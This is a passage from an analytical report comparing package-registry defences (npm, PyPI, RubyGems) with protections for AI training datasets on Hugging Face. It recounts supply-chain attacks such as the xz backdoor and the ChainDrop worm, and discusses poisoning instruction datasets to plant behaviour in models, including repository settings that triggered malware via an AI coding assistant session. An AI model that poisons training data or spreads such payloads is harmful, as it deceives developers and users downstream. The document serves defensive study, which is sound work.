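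The scan also covered only models, not datasets. A similar scan of datasets could search for hidden programs, but it would not show whether the datasets' answers were honest.

One of the two publishers uploaded models whose harmful part was inactive, then activated it days later. A user who carefully examined an early version might have approved a repository that later became dangerous. Datasets can also change after release, so a check applies only to the version examined.

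### What Hugging Face checks

Each time a publisher changes a repository, including a dataset repository, Hugging Face scans every file for malware, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Cisco, a network equipment company, provides the scanning with an updated version of the open-source antivirus program ClamAV. If the scanner marks a file as unsafe, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

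Other scanners look for more specific problems, such as harmful code in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file, or passwords that publishers uploaded by accident. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes how JFrog examines code inside model files and tries to tell harmful code from harmless code. The security company Protect AI supplies another scanner for pickle files and similar formats.

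These tools miss some of the attacks they are meant to catch. In March 2026 a repository disguised as a Qwen2 language model contained a small file that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Researchers found the repository after it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Antivirus and pickle scanners also did not flag the models that Düzgün found.

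These scanners would have even less to detect in a poisoned instruction dataset. A record that recommends a particular law firm is ordinary text, and an example of insecure code may look like any other programming answer, so even a perfect malware scanner would pass both. In 2024 Protect AI quoted Hugging Face as telling people in its documentation that checking whether something is safe is "your responsibility as a user".

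### Who can remove a dataset and who finds out

A dataset's owner can delete it, and Hugging Face can remove or disable it. Anyone else can report it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion where the person reporting it describes the problem. People can also email security reports to the company, which avoids alerting an attacker.

Short of removing content, the company's staff can ask the publisher for changes, stop ranking the content, restrict interactions or suspend the account, according to the company's content policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy treats malicious code as grounds for immediate action. Publishers can contest a decision by sending a complaint to the company's legal address.

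It is less clear how the policy would apply to planted text. Hugging Face told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content" broke its rules, and it disabled PoisonGPT although the model contained no malware. The same reasoning could cover a dataset made to mislead a model. But Huynh and Hardouin had announced what they did, whereas a curator accused of poisoning could say the bad records were mistakes.

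Hugging Face's decisions about what to remove are not always easy to predict. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the company had removed one model advertised for offensive hacking but left others with similar descriptions online. The company did not answer questions about the difference. It may have had a good reason, but without an explanation, other publishers can't tell what the rule is.

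The table shows who is likely to hear about a problem at each step.

| Step | Who can act next | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner marks a file as unsafe | The owner, whom Hugging Face advises to remove it | Visitors to the repository |
| A user reports a repository | The owner or Hugging Face | Anyone who reads the discussion |
| Staff restrict a repository | The owner, who may be able to fix it | The owner, in at least some cases |

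In a case of the third kind, Hugging Face staff member no-mad told the owners of a Space that the company had restricted it (*Illegal or restricted content*). The owners could still edit the Space, and no-mad offered to restore it once they had fixed the problem.

The table does not cover people who have already downloaded a file. The actions that ConductAtlas quotes from the policy do not include contacting them, although the list is open-ended. A warning on a repository's page reaches only people who revisit the page, and a developer who downloaded a dataset six months ago has little reason to return. Gated datasets are a partial exception, because the curator can see which accounts requested access.

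### Whether anyone has poisoned a public instruction dataset

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a public instruction dataset to change the models trained on it. As far as Hugging Face could tell, the July intruder did not alter any public data. Huynh and Hardouin edited a finished model directly, and the criminals who published fake models in 2026 were trying to run code on other people's computers.

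Criminals may prefer malicious code to planted answers because it pays sooner. Software that steals a password can make money the same day. A planted answer is useful only if somebody chooses the dataset, trains a model on it, and releases that model to people who ask the right question. This delay would matter less to someone who wanted to spread propaganda or weaken the code that a popular assistant writes.

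Poisoning is also harder to confirm. Security researchers can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and watch what it does. To test a suspicious dataset, they might have to train a model and guess which questions would reveal the planted behaviour. If they found it, they would still need evidence that the publisher intended it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

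### Depending on one host

Most open instruction datasets are on Hugging Face, so a security failure there could affect many unrelated projects. An intruder with enough access could alter several popular datasets within days. Combining datasets from different curators would offer little protection, because a developer might have downloaded them all from the same site.

The same company also decides what stays online. In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, which by then had more than 18 million users, for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA publishes its own datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference, so the owner of the main host would also decide complaints about competing datasets. The promise may be sincere, but curators would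 have no vote if NVIDIA changed the policy.

Having one main host also makes some problems much easier to fix. When Hugging Face closed the faulty paths in July, individual curators did not have to repair their own systems. Düzgün could examine millions of models because they were all in one place, and Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious ones by 29 November. Unlike an individual curator, Hugging Face could also warn users about a faulty dataset on both the original page and copies made with its duplicate button, provided it had kept a record of where those copies came from.

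Removing a file from one site doesn't remove copies on other sites, however. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an identical copy of one of the malicious files was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Spreading datasets across several hosts would limit the damage from an intrusion at any one of them, but each host would have to learn about a bad file and remove its own copy.

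## How software package registries responded to supply chain attacks

Programmers build most software largely from other people's code. They download it from a package registry in packages, which are reusable pieces of code for jobs such as reading a date or storing data. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package that a program needs is called a dependency. Most packages have dependencies of their own, so installing one package may bring in hundreds, nearly all written by strangers.

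In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victims already use. A malicious version of one popular package can run on the computers of everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of it because another package installed it automatically. Almost anyone can publish on a registry, as on Hugging Face, and nobody could read everything published there. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files in 2025. Registries have a longer history of serious incidents than dataset hosts, and they have changed their rules several times in response.

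### An author withdraws left-pad

In March 2016 the messaging company Kik wanted the name of a package that belonged to the programmer Azer Koçulu. He refused to give it up, but npm transferred the name to the company, and he removed all of his packages, more than 270, in protest. One was left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of text. Babel, a tool that many JavaScript projects use, depended on it. Thousands of projects stopped working, and npm took what it called the "unprecedented" step of restoring the package (ADTmag, 2016).

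Koçulu had used a right that npm gave every author, not attacked the registry, and npm admitted that it should already have been prepared for the consequences. Under the new policy (InfoQ, 2016), authors could still withdraw a version freely in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if other packages depended on it. If an author removed every version of a package, npm would put a placeholder under its name so that nobody could upload something malicious there.

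These limits would have kept left-pad online. They also made it harder for authors to withdraw a version when they had a good reason to, which became a problem ten years later.

### A stranger takes over event-stream

In 2018 a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to take over event-stream, a popular npm package. Its author, Dominic Tarr, handed over full publishing rights, according to the security company Snyk. Right9ctrl made some harmless changes, then on 9 September released version 3.3.6, which added a dependency on an obscure package called flatmap-stream.

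The flatmap-stream package was harmless at first too. A malicious version, 0.1.1, followed on 5 October and was designed to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet program. Because event-stream accepted any compatible later version of flatmap-stream, new installations picked up the malware automatically.

npm's security team heard about it on 26 November, 52 days later. A developer had been trying to find out why another tool, nodemon, was printing a warning about an outdated function, and the malware turned out to be the cause. npm removed the malicious versions and took ownership of event-stream, as npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* recounts. Tarr could not have removed them himself, because he had given up his publishing rights.

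Two months before the handover, npm had introduced optional two-factor login for packages, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This would not have helped, since right9ctrl had not stolen anyone's password. npm responded mainly with a public advisory that other companies could use to block the malware, and it did not begin vetting new maintainers.

### xz Utils and the contributor who waited

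From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes to xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. The project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was short of time, and several other accounts, possibly belonging to the same people, pressed him to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two of them, in early 2024, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. It would have let the attacker run commands on many servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

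Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by accident, before most Linux systems had adopted the affected versions. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes "a few odd symptoms" on a test edition of Debian Linux, where logins used too much processing power and a memory-checking tool reported errors. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy of xz.

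Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both releases, so the signatures were genuine. Two-factor login would have shown only that Jia Tan was logging in, and a signed build record would have named a project where Jia Tan was authorized to publish.

Comparing the release with its public source code might have worked better, because Freund found that one part of the backdoor existed only in the release files. But xz releases routinely included extra, automatically generated files, so a difference would not have looked suspicious on its own. Jia Tan could also have added that part to the public code, though somebody would have been more likely to notice it there.

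*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such comparisons work on packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, the Rust registry. The study's software found each package's source code, rebuilt the package and compared the result with the published file, ignoring differences that could not affect how the code ran, such as those in documentation. Of the rebuilds that finished, about 53% to 87% matched, depending on the registry.

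Most of the mismatches examined had ordinary causes, such as a different version of a build tool, so a registry that treated every mismatch as an attack would raise many false alarms. The software also often failed to identify which version of the source a package came from. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to their source code.

Users got xz from Linux distributions rather than a package registry, and no registry rule followed directly from the attack. In April 2024 two open-source foundations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, advised maintainers to be wary of strangers who push hard for publishing rights. The advice is sensible but can be hard to follow for an overworked maintainer, who may have few other offers of help.

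### Worms that steal publishing credentials

On 14 September 2025, GitHub, which runs npm, learned of a worm (self-spreading malware) that researchers called Shai-Hulud. It ran as soon as someone installed an infected package, because npm packages could include scripts that run on installation. It searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of that person's packages, and the next people to install them could spread it further.

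GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads with known signs of the malware, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. A second wave followed in November. The two waves together compromised more than 1,000 packages, according to the security company ReversingLabs, whose count appears in Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

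The worm exploited long-lived tokens that maintainers kept on laptops and in automated build systems. GitHub announced that it would retire npm's older tokens and make new publishing tokens expire within seven days. It would also require two-factor authentication for anyone publishing from their own computer.

The most common second factor is a six-digit code from a phone app. An attacker can collect the code through a fake login page and use it on the real site within seconds. GitHub therefore planned to move npm's users to FIDO, a standard in which the security key or phone works only with the genuine site. PyPI has required a second factor of some kind since 1 January 2024, and reported at the end of 2025 that more than 52% of its active users had a phishing-resistant one.

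Two-factor login alone doesn't protect tokens, though, because their purpose is to let software publish when nobody is there to type a code.

### Publishing without a stored password

Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A maintainer tells the registry which source repository, and which automated workflow in it, may publish the package.
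2. When the workflow runs, the service that runs it, often GitHub Actions, issues a signed statement naming the repository and workflow.
3. The registry checks the signature and compares the names with the maintainer's entry.
4. If they match, the registry accepts the upload, using a credential that soon expires.

The workflow can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that links the hash of the finished package to the source code and workflow used to build it. On PyPI, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default. An attacker who steals a password and uploads a package by hand can't easily produce one. In March 2026, an attacker hijacked the account behind axios, a popular npm package for web requests. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) describes the missing attestation as the clearest warning sign.

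Estimates of adoption differ because researchers count different things. On PyPI, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in the four registries. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found them for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Those samples included only packages with regular releases, whereas a whole registry contains many abandoned packages.

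### TanStack and the misuse of a trusted workflow

In about six minutes on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. The attacker exploited the trusted workflow and did not steal an npm token. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains how the attack worked.

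The attacker first proposed a change to TanStack's source code. An automated job ran the attacker's code to test the proposal, and the code planted malware in a cache of reusable files. TanStack's release workflow later loaded the same cache. The malware then took the workflow's identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The token was valid and came from the right workflow, so npm accepted the packages.

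Outside researchers reported the attack in less than half an hour. TanStack's account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, attributes some of that speed to luck, because the malware broke the project's tests. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The rule that npm adopted after left-pad then stopped TanStack's maintainers from withdrawing the malicious versions of nearly all of the 42 packages, because other packages depended on them. The maintainers could only mark these versions as deprecated, which warns users but still lets them install the package, and wait for npm's staff to remove them. TanStack estimates that this delayed removal by hours. The attack also let an intruder reach the GitHub environment of Grafana Labs, a software company that used the packages, though not its customers' production systems, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review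 for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

In May, GitHub introduced staged publishing, which it had been planning since at least December 2025. Staged publishing holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. TanStack's account lists the lack of any such review as a weakness of trusted publishing. Staged publishing is optional, however, and maintainers who use it lose some of the convenience of automatic releases. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with others, and made the usual tool for fetching code refuse outsiders' code in the riskiest situations.

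### ChainDrop and the valid attestation

The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 showed that a package with a valid attestation can still contain malware. The worm started when an attacker hijacked the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage package with about 150 million weekly downloads. The attacker added malware to the source code and started the project's normal release process. The malicious version, keyv 6.0.0, had a valid attestation, which accurately recorded the altered source code.

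Likhith points out that an attestation can show which source code went into a package but not whether anyone authorised it. The attacker also disguised the change by adding a test that made the malicious script look like an intended feature, and deleted the test shortly before the release.

The worm infected 11 of the maintainer's packages, then used credentials stolen from other victims to infect 433 more in under four hours. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, sells protection against such attacks, but *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a similar total.

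Staged publishing would probably have stopped the first eleven releases if the maintainer had turned it on. The attacker controlled the GitHub account, but nothing in Likhith's description suggests that the attacker also had the second factor for npm. Many of the later victims lost credentials that allowed publishing without approval, which staged publishing is also meant to prevent.

GitHub has begun to close another route with version 12 of npm's installer, which doesn't run packages' installation scripts unless the user approves them. ChainDrop used such a script, but Microsoft (2026) investigated a July 2026 attack on the AsyncAPI packages in which the malware ran when a program loaded the package, so it didn't need one. The keyv repository also contained hidden settings that started the worm when a programmer opened the project in a popular code editor or began a session there with the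 AI assistant Claude Code. Turning off installation scripts slows a worm's spread but doesn't make a malicious package safe to use.

### Quarantine and public advisories

Deleting a suspicious package protects users quickly but is hard to undo. PyPI therefore introduced quarantine in 2024, which stops people from easily installing a project while administrators investigate. If the report was a false alarm, they can restore the project with its history intact (PyPI, 2024). Since August 2025, PyPI has also published each project's status in a form that installation tools can read, so these tools can show programmers that a project is in quarantine or that its maintainers have archived it (PyPI, 2025).

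An advisory is a public notice that lists the affected package and versions and explains what users should do. GitLab's *Critical severity vulnerability that affects event-stream and flatmap-stream* advises users of event-stream 3.3.6 to return to version 3.3.4 or upgrade to the latest version 4. After npm issued an advisory, Microsoft blocked the harmful versions in Azure DevOps, its service for building software (Microsoft's *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages*). A program can compare an advisory with a list of installed packages, so the person who discovers a fault does not need to know who uses the package. Nobody had such a list when Argilla found the faulty scores in UltraFeedback.

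Registries also search for malware themselves. GitHub scans every new version on npm. The registry receives over 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. A person checks each detection before GitHub acts on it. Without that check, a false alarm rate of just 1% would block about 300 honest publishers every day.

### Lock files and waiting periods

Programmers often accept a range of versions for a dependency, such as any version of flatmap-stream from 0.1.0 up to but not including 0.2.0. A lock file records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and usually the hash of each file. The installer then fetches the same files each time and stops if a hash doesn't match. A team that had created its lock file in September 2018 would have kept the harmless flatmap-stream 0.1.0 when the malicious version came out in October.

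In March 2026, attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for working with language models (PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026)). *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes they were available. Of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases. Their users may still have had their own lock files, so the 88% isn't an estimate of the share of users exposed.

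A lock file that is never updated keeps out security fixes as well as attacks, and one created on the day of an attack may lock in the malware. Lock files would not have prevented the left-pad failures either, because they record which file to fetch but don't store a copy of it.

Another protection is a cooldown, which makes software wait before installing a new version. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, has waited at least three days by default since July 2026, except for security fixes. The installer pnpm waits one day by default, but installs a newer version if no older one fits.

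### What the measurements show

To compare these protections, Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish on npm or PyPI. They involved 41 malicious versions, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40.

He also tested an optional pnpm rule that refuses a version if its evidence of origin, such as an attestation, is weaker than an earlier version's. The rule flagged 17 of the 41. It missed the others because their packages had never published such evidence. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, since pnpm checked whether an attestation was present but not whether it named the right repository.

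The pnpm rule also blocked legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with it, 16 failed. Fourteen failed because of a single release, semver 6.3.1, which a maintainer had published by hand to fix a security flaw in an older version. In the axios attack, the maintainers' version 0.30.3 and the attacker's 0.30.4 came from the same account and neither had an attestation, so a rule lenient enough to accept 0.30.3 would also have accepted 0.30.4.

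The impressive results for cooldowns come from attacks that somebody caught and documented, mostly on well-known packages that security companies watch closely. Attacks on obscure packages can last much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports a campaign of eight malicious npm packages that began in August 2023 and came to light in October 2026.

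A cooldown also works only if somebody examines the new version during the wait. Automated scanners do this. StepSecurity, for example, flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. But Freund noticed the xz backdoor because he was already running the new version. If everyone had waited a month to install it, the discovery might have come a month later.

Unlike Santos-Grueiro's 12, the table includes attacks that did not depend on stolen credentials. The answers in the last column are estimates.

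| Attack | How the attacker could publish | Time from malicious release to public discovery | Would a one-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | The author gave away the rights | 52 days | No |
| xz Utils | Earned the rights over two years | About five weeks | No |
| LiteLLM | Stolen token | 46 minutes or less | Yes |
| TanStack | Malware inside the trusted workflow | Under 30 minutes | Probably |
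| keyv (ChainDrop) | Hijacked GitHub account | 43 minutes | Yes |

The two attackers with legitimate publishing rights went undetected the longest, and people found each of them by investigating an odd technical symptom. No rule in this section would reliably have caught either one. By contrast, the keyv case was discovered quickly, more because of routine scanning than chance, and npm had restored the older version about an hour and 40 minutes after the release.

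Trusted publishing probably reduces theft because it leaves fewer tokens to steal, but nobody has measured how many attacks it has prevented. Attackers have still got around it, and Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that were published through each package's own trusted publisher.

PyPI's staff handled 66% of malware reports within four hours in 2025 and 92% within 24 hours. These times don't include how long the malware was online before someone reported it. ReversingLabs found 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, 43% fewer than the year before, while npm accounted for 90% of the malicious packages it found. PyPI's rules may have contributed to the drop. Attackers may also have moved to npm, or ReversingLabs may have missed more malicious packages on PyPI.

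### A company's registry and a foundation's registry

All these rules depend on whoever runs the registry. npm was an independent company until 2020, when it was bought by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Shared ownership helped after the TanStack attack, because GitHub could change both the registry and the build service that the attacker had exploited. It also means many npm projects depend on one company for their source code, their releases and the identity checks between them. In the keyv case, one hijacked GitHub account was enough to get through all three.

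Users have little recourse if the operator makes a mistake. In January 2018 npm wrongly removed a user and blocked all 102 of that user's packages, including some that many projects relied on (npm's *Incident report*). npm explained the error publicly, but the packages' users could do nothing until the company acted. The left-pad affair also began with npm's decision to take a package name from one publisher and give it to another.

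The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit whose members elect its board, runs PyPI. It publishes detailed reports on security incidents and develops many of its technical standards through a public proposal process. PyPI still depends on companies for donated services, including Amazon's cloud business and Fastly, which delivers its downloads. PyPI once traced some failed downloads to both a misconfiguration in Fastly's network and its own settings.

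### The dispute over RubyGems

At RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, nobody had settled who was in charge. Ruby Central, a non-profit, ran the registry's website and paid for some of its development. A group of long-standing maintainers, some of whom it paid, looked after the source code of the registry and its installation tools. In September 2025 Ruby Central took control of the project's GitHub accounts and removed those maintainers' access.

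Ruby Central said it was responsible for the security of a service that companies around the world relied on. After recent attacks on other registries, it wanted to limit administrative access to people with a formal agreement, and it described the restrictions as temporary. One of its board members later wrote that the organization had faced a deadline to tighten control or lose funding.

The maintainers replied that Ruby Central had paid for the service but did not own the source code, which volunteers had built over many years. Ellen Dash, one of the maintainers removed, called the removal a hostile takeover. The maintainers had been working on written governance rules for the project, and they saw no emergency that justified removing their access without agreement.

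Ruby Central had a reasonable security argument, since every account with publishing rights is another one that attackers could steal. TanStack made the same point about its own seven maintainers. But removing experienced people abruptly also creates risks. Ruby Central had not changed the main password to its cloud account, and at the end of September it discovered that a former maintainer could still get in. It reported no evidence of harm to users' data.

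In October 2025 the team that develops the Ruby language took over the installation tools' source code, while Ruby Central continued to run the registry. This settlement separated owning the code from running the service, two roles that the sides had understood differently from the start. Some of the former maintainers set up an alternative server, gem.coop.

### Who pays for the checks

Each new rule creates more work for someone. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 with one full-time safety employee, Mike Fiedler, along with volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI also restored 2,221 individual accounts that year. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, provides money for Fiedler's post, so the arrangement depends on the fund's willingness to renew its support.

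In September 2025 the organisations behind PyPI, crates.io, Maven Central and several other registries published a joint appeal called *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*. They argued that companies use the registries on an industrial scale while a few donors and sponsors cover most of the cost. Automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly instead of keeping a copy. The organisations suggested partnerships with large users and paid tiers for the heaviest ones, while keeping ordinary access free.

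Paid tiers could bring in steadier money, but they would also give the largest customers more influence over a shared service. Grants, meanwhile, come with conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew a $1.5 million proposal to the US National Science Foundation because it would not accept the grant's restrictions on diversity programmes. PyPI relied mainly on reports of malicious packages after publication, and the grant would have paid for tools to check every package automatically on upload.

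## Which registry rules work for datasets

Most of the tools that package registries use against tampering already exist for datasets on Hugging Face. They protect files, so they work about as well on a table of questions and answers as on a program. They can't catch answers that were wrong when written. The faulty scores in UltraFeedback didn't come from an intruder, so a rule borrowed from software has to do more than keep intruders out to catch similar faults.

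### Fixed versions and hashes

Hugging Face keeps a version history for each dataset and gives every change its own identifier. If developers specify an identifier when loading a dataset, they get the same records every time, much as a lock file fixes the version of a package. Otherwise, they get the newest version. Hugging Face doesn't require developers to specify a version, and it is unclear how many training projects do.

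Pinning a dataset to one version would stop someone who stole a curator's access token from getting altered records into other people's next training runs. Pinning also has fewer drawbacks for datasets than for software, because plain text needs no security patches and few training runs need records uploaded the day before. For the same reason, waiting a week or two before using a new version would cause little inconvenience. But the wait would offer less protection than it does for software packages, because no service scans the answers in a new dataset version during that time.

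A fixed version of a dataset is useful only while people can still get the file. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* discusses the case of the Pile, a large text collection that EleutherAI used to train its Pythia models. The Pile went offline after a copyright allegation, so anyone who wants to check those models against their training data needs a copy made earlier.

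The hash of a whole file can't show whether a merged dataset contains that file's records. *MILD*, a proposal submitted to the US standards institute NIST, would have AI companies disclose a hash for each item in their training data so that rights holders and regulators could search for copied works without seeing the data. Curators could track faults the same way. At 32 bytes per hash, a list for the 939,000 records in the Tülu 3 mixture would be about 30 megabytes. A curator who found 200 wrong answers could publish their hashes, and anyone with a merged or renamed copy could find the matching records with a short script. Curators often keep old questions and replace the answers, so it would be best to hash the two separately, though a search would still miss any text in which even one sentence had been reworded.

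### Verified publishers and signatures

Curators on Hugging Face can sign their changes with a private key, and the site marks a change as verified if the signature matches a key on the curator's account. In 2025 OpenSSF released a tool for signing models. It signs a folder of files, so curators could use it for datasets too, though neither kind of signing is required.

Signing a dataset would help users tell EleutherAI from the misspelled "EleuterAI", provided they already knew which key belonged to the real group. It would also help them detect an altered copy on another site. But a signature doesn't show whether the contributions are good. If OpenAssistant had signed its final files, the signature would have been valid despite the wrong answers in them.

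Attestations could be more useful because they could record, for example, that a particular script combined version 12 of one dataset with version 3 of another. Auditors now reconstruct such links by reading dataset cards. If the script only filtered and merged records, anyone could rerun it and compare the results. Synthetic data is harder to check because a model usually produces different output on a second run, and its provider may have retired it.

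Identity rules could drive away good contributors who may have sound reasons to stay anonymous, such as people who document caste slurs or write advice on leaving a violent partner. But two-factor login and signing keys don't require a legal name. They show that whoever is publishing today also controlled the account last month. Only the few people who can change the published files need them. OpenAssistant could have required security keys from its administrators without asking anything more of its 13,000 volunteers.

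Anonymity makes vetting less reliable, because a project that accepts an answer after three favourable reviews can't easily tell whether one person wrote all three from different accounts. The project could give less weight to reviews from new accounts, which would slow down honest newcomers but wouldn't require them to prove their identity.

### Ingredient lists

Companies that buy software increasingly ask for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components. Several formats now cover datasets as well.

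| Format | Maintained by | What it can record |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant | MLCommons, an engineering consortium | A dataset's files, columns and licence, and since version 1.1 its ancestry and permitted uses |
| SPDX 3.0 | The Linux Foundation | A dataset's size, origin and known biases, and which models trained on it |
| CycloneDX | OWASP, a security non-profit | The components of a model, including its training datasets |

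Hugging Face automatically generates a basic Croissant file for many datasets, so volunteers don't have to write one. Hugging Face can fill in the file names, columns and licence tag, but only the curator knows where the records came from.

According to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, Croissant 1.1 lets users "trace a dataset's lineage through entities, activities, and agents". For the pairs used to train Zephyr, the entities would be UltraFeedback and the new file, the activity would be choosing answers by their overall score, and the agent would be Hugging Face's H4 team. With entries like these, a program could have listed every dataset built from the faulty scores. But someone has to write the entries, and about half of the datasets in the 2026 ancestry graph had no recorded source.

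The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, is trying to set a minimum standard through its Open Trusted Data Initiative. Wampler (2025) lists the initiative's criteria for open data in *Open Trusted Data Initiative (OTDI) Overview*: an open licence must cover every item, the dataset's origin and history must be known, and somebody must have managed it carefully from the start. In *Announcing the Open Trusted Data Initiative (OTDI) draft v0.1 dataset specification*, the AI Alliance turns these criteria into metadata fields for a dataset card or Croissant file, and asks the public to help refine them. The initiative also plans a searchable catalogue of qualifying datasets, and software to test whether the claims made about them are accurate.

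Few existing instruction datasets would meet the licence criterion. Most datasets with permissive labels lack the licence text, and the maintainers of a collection that includes ChatGPT's answers may be unable to show that its licence covers all of those answers. The criterion on careful management is harder to test, because a program can check that a field contains text but not whether anyone reviewed the records.

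The AI Alliance's card template requires details of every source, including its provenance and licence. Finding them is a lot of work for a volunteer who merges seven old collections, and some details may no longer be available. It is much easier to record them when the data is collected, because a website can save the date, the licence and the contributor's account with each message. The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* describes a comparable minimum for the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text in which each document has an author or owner, a licence and a link to the original.

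The initiative has had trouble with its own staffing. IBM, Sony and Cornell University are among its contributors, but a page of the AI Alliance's website listed the initiative's steering committee and maintainers as "coming soon".

### Advisories, recall notices and stewards

The closest thing to a dataset advisory today is a discussion thread or an appendix to a paper. A proper advisory would need the hashes of the faulty records as well as the dataset's name and version, because copies often have new names. It could also include a few test questions for developers to check models they had already trained.

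A public list of such advisories might have warned the researchers who trained on Skywork's Magpie Ultra pairs more than a year after another team had found the stray marker. But the list would need an editor, who would soon receive complaints that a dataset is biased or too cautious. A workable rule would be to list only faults that a second person can reproduce, such as a score that contradicts its critique, and leave disputes about values to the dataset's own page.

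A recall notice goes directly to users. Hugging Face could in principle message people who duplicated a dataset on the site, people who requested access to it if it was gated, and developers whose models list it as training data. Few developers declare their training data, so the last group would leave out the makers of most affected models.

Someone has to write both kinds of notice. ODI recommends that a dataset's documentation name an owner or steward and give a public contact for reporting faults. Adding a name is easy, but OpenAssistant's final card lacks one. Paying the person is harder. PyPI's safety employee can often settle a malware report by examining the code, but a dataset steward would have to look up tenancy law or find someone who reads Tamil, and would probably handle fewer reports.

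### Where the comparison fails

Registries can automate much of their work because malicious code has to take some action a scanner can look for, such as opening a network connection or reading a password file, but no scanner can reliably recognise a harmful answer. Even the best filter in Furukawa and Oprea's tests flagged more harmless records than poisoned ones, so a host that quarantined datasets based on such flags would block many honest curators. The host would also have to decide which answers count as harmful, which is a political question for some topics and a factual one for others.

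Models are also harder to repair than programs. A program that depends on a faulty package can install the corrected version the same day, but the maker of a model trained on faulty data has to retrain it, or train it further on examples that correct the fault and then test whether that worked. However, later tampering with the training data can't affect a finished model, whereas a program may download its packages again every time somebody builds it.

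The hardest difference to overcome is that people change datasets when they copy them. A program usually installs a package under its original name and with its version number. Dataset makers rename columns, drop records, translate questions and have models rewrite the answers, and any of these changes can stop the copy from matching the original. If Lambert's explanation for the test questions in Magpie Ultra is right, that dataset is an extreme case, because a model reproduced the questions without anyone copying them in. A list of source datasets wouldn't help there, because the curator wouldn't know to include the test set.

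### An invented recall

In this example, with invented names and figures, volunteers publish HomeAnswers, a dataset of 20,000 questions and answers about renting. In 600 answers, they tell tenants that the deadline for responding to eviction papers is 30 days, when the law gives them 10. Another curator copies the whole dataset into Everyday-Mix. A third takes questions from Everyday-Mix, has a language model rewrite the answers, and publishes the result as Everyday-Refined. This dataset has 200,000 records, including 400 of the affected questions, and 250 of their rewritten answers still give the wrong deadline. A small company then trains its model, Harbour-8B, on Everyday-Refined, three steps after the error was introduced in HomeAnswers.

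A tenants' lawyer notices the error, and the news travels like this:

1. The HomeAnswers volunteers publish a corrected version, with hashes of the 600 questions and answers and 20 test questions about deadlines.
2. The card for Everyday-Mix names HomeAnswers as a source, so the host can alert its curator, who finds the 600 records by their hashes and replaces them.
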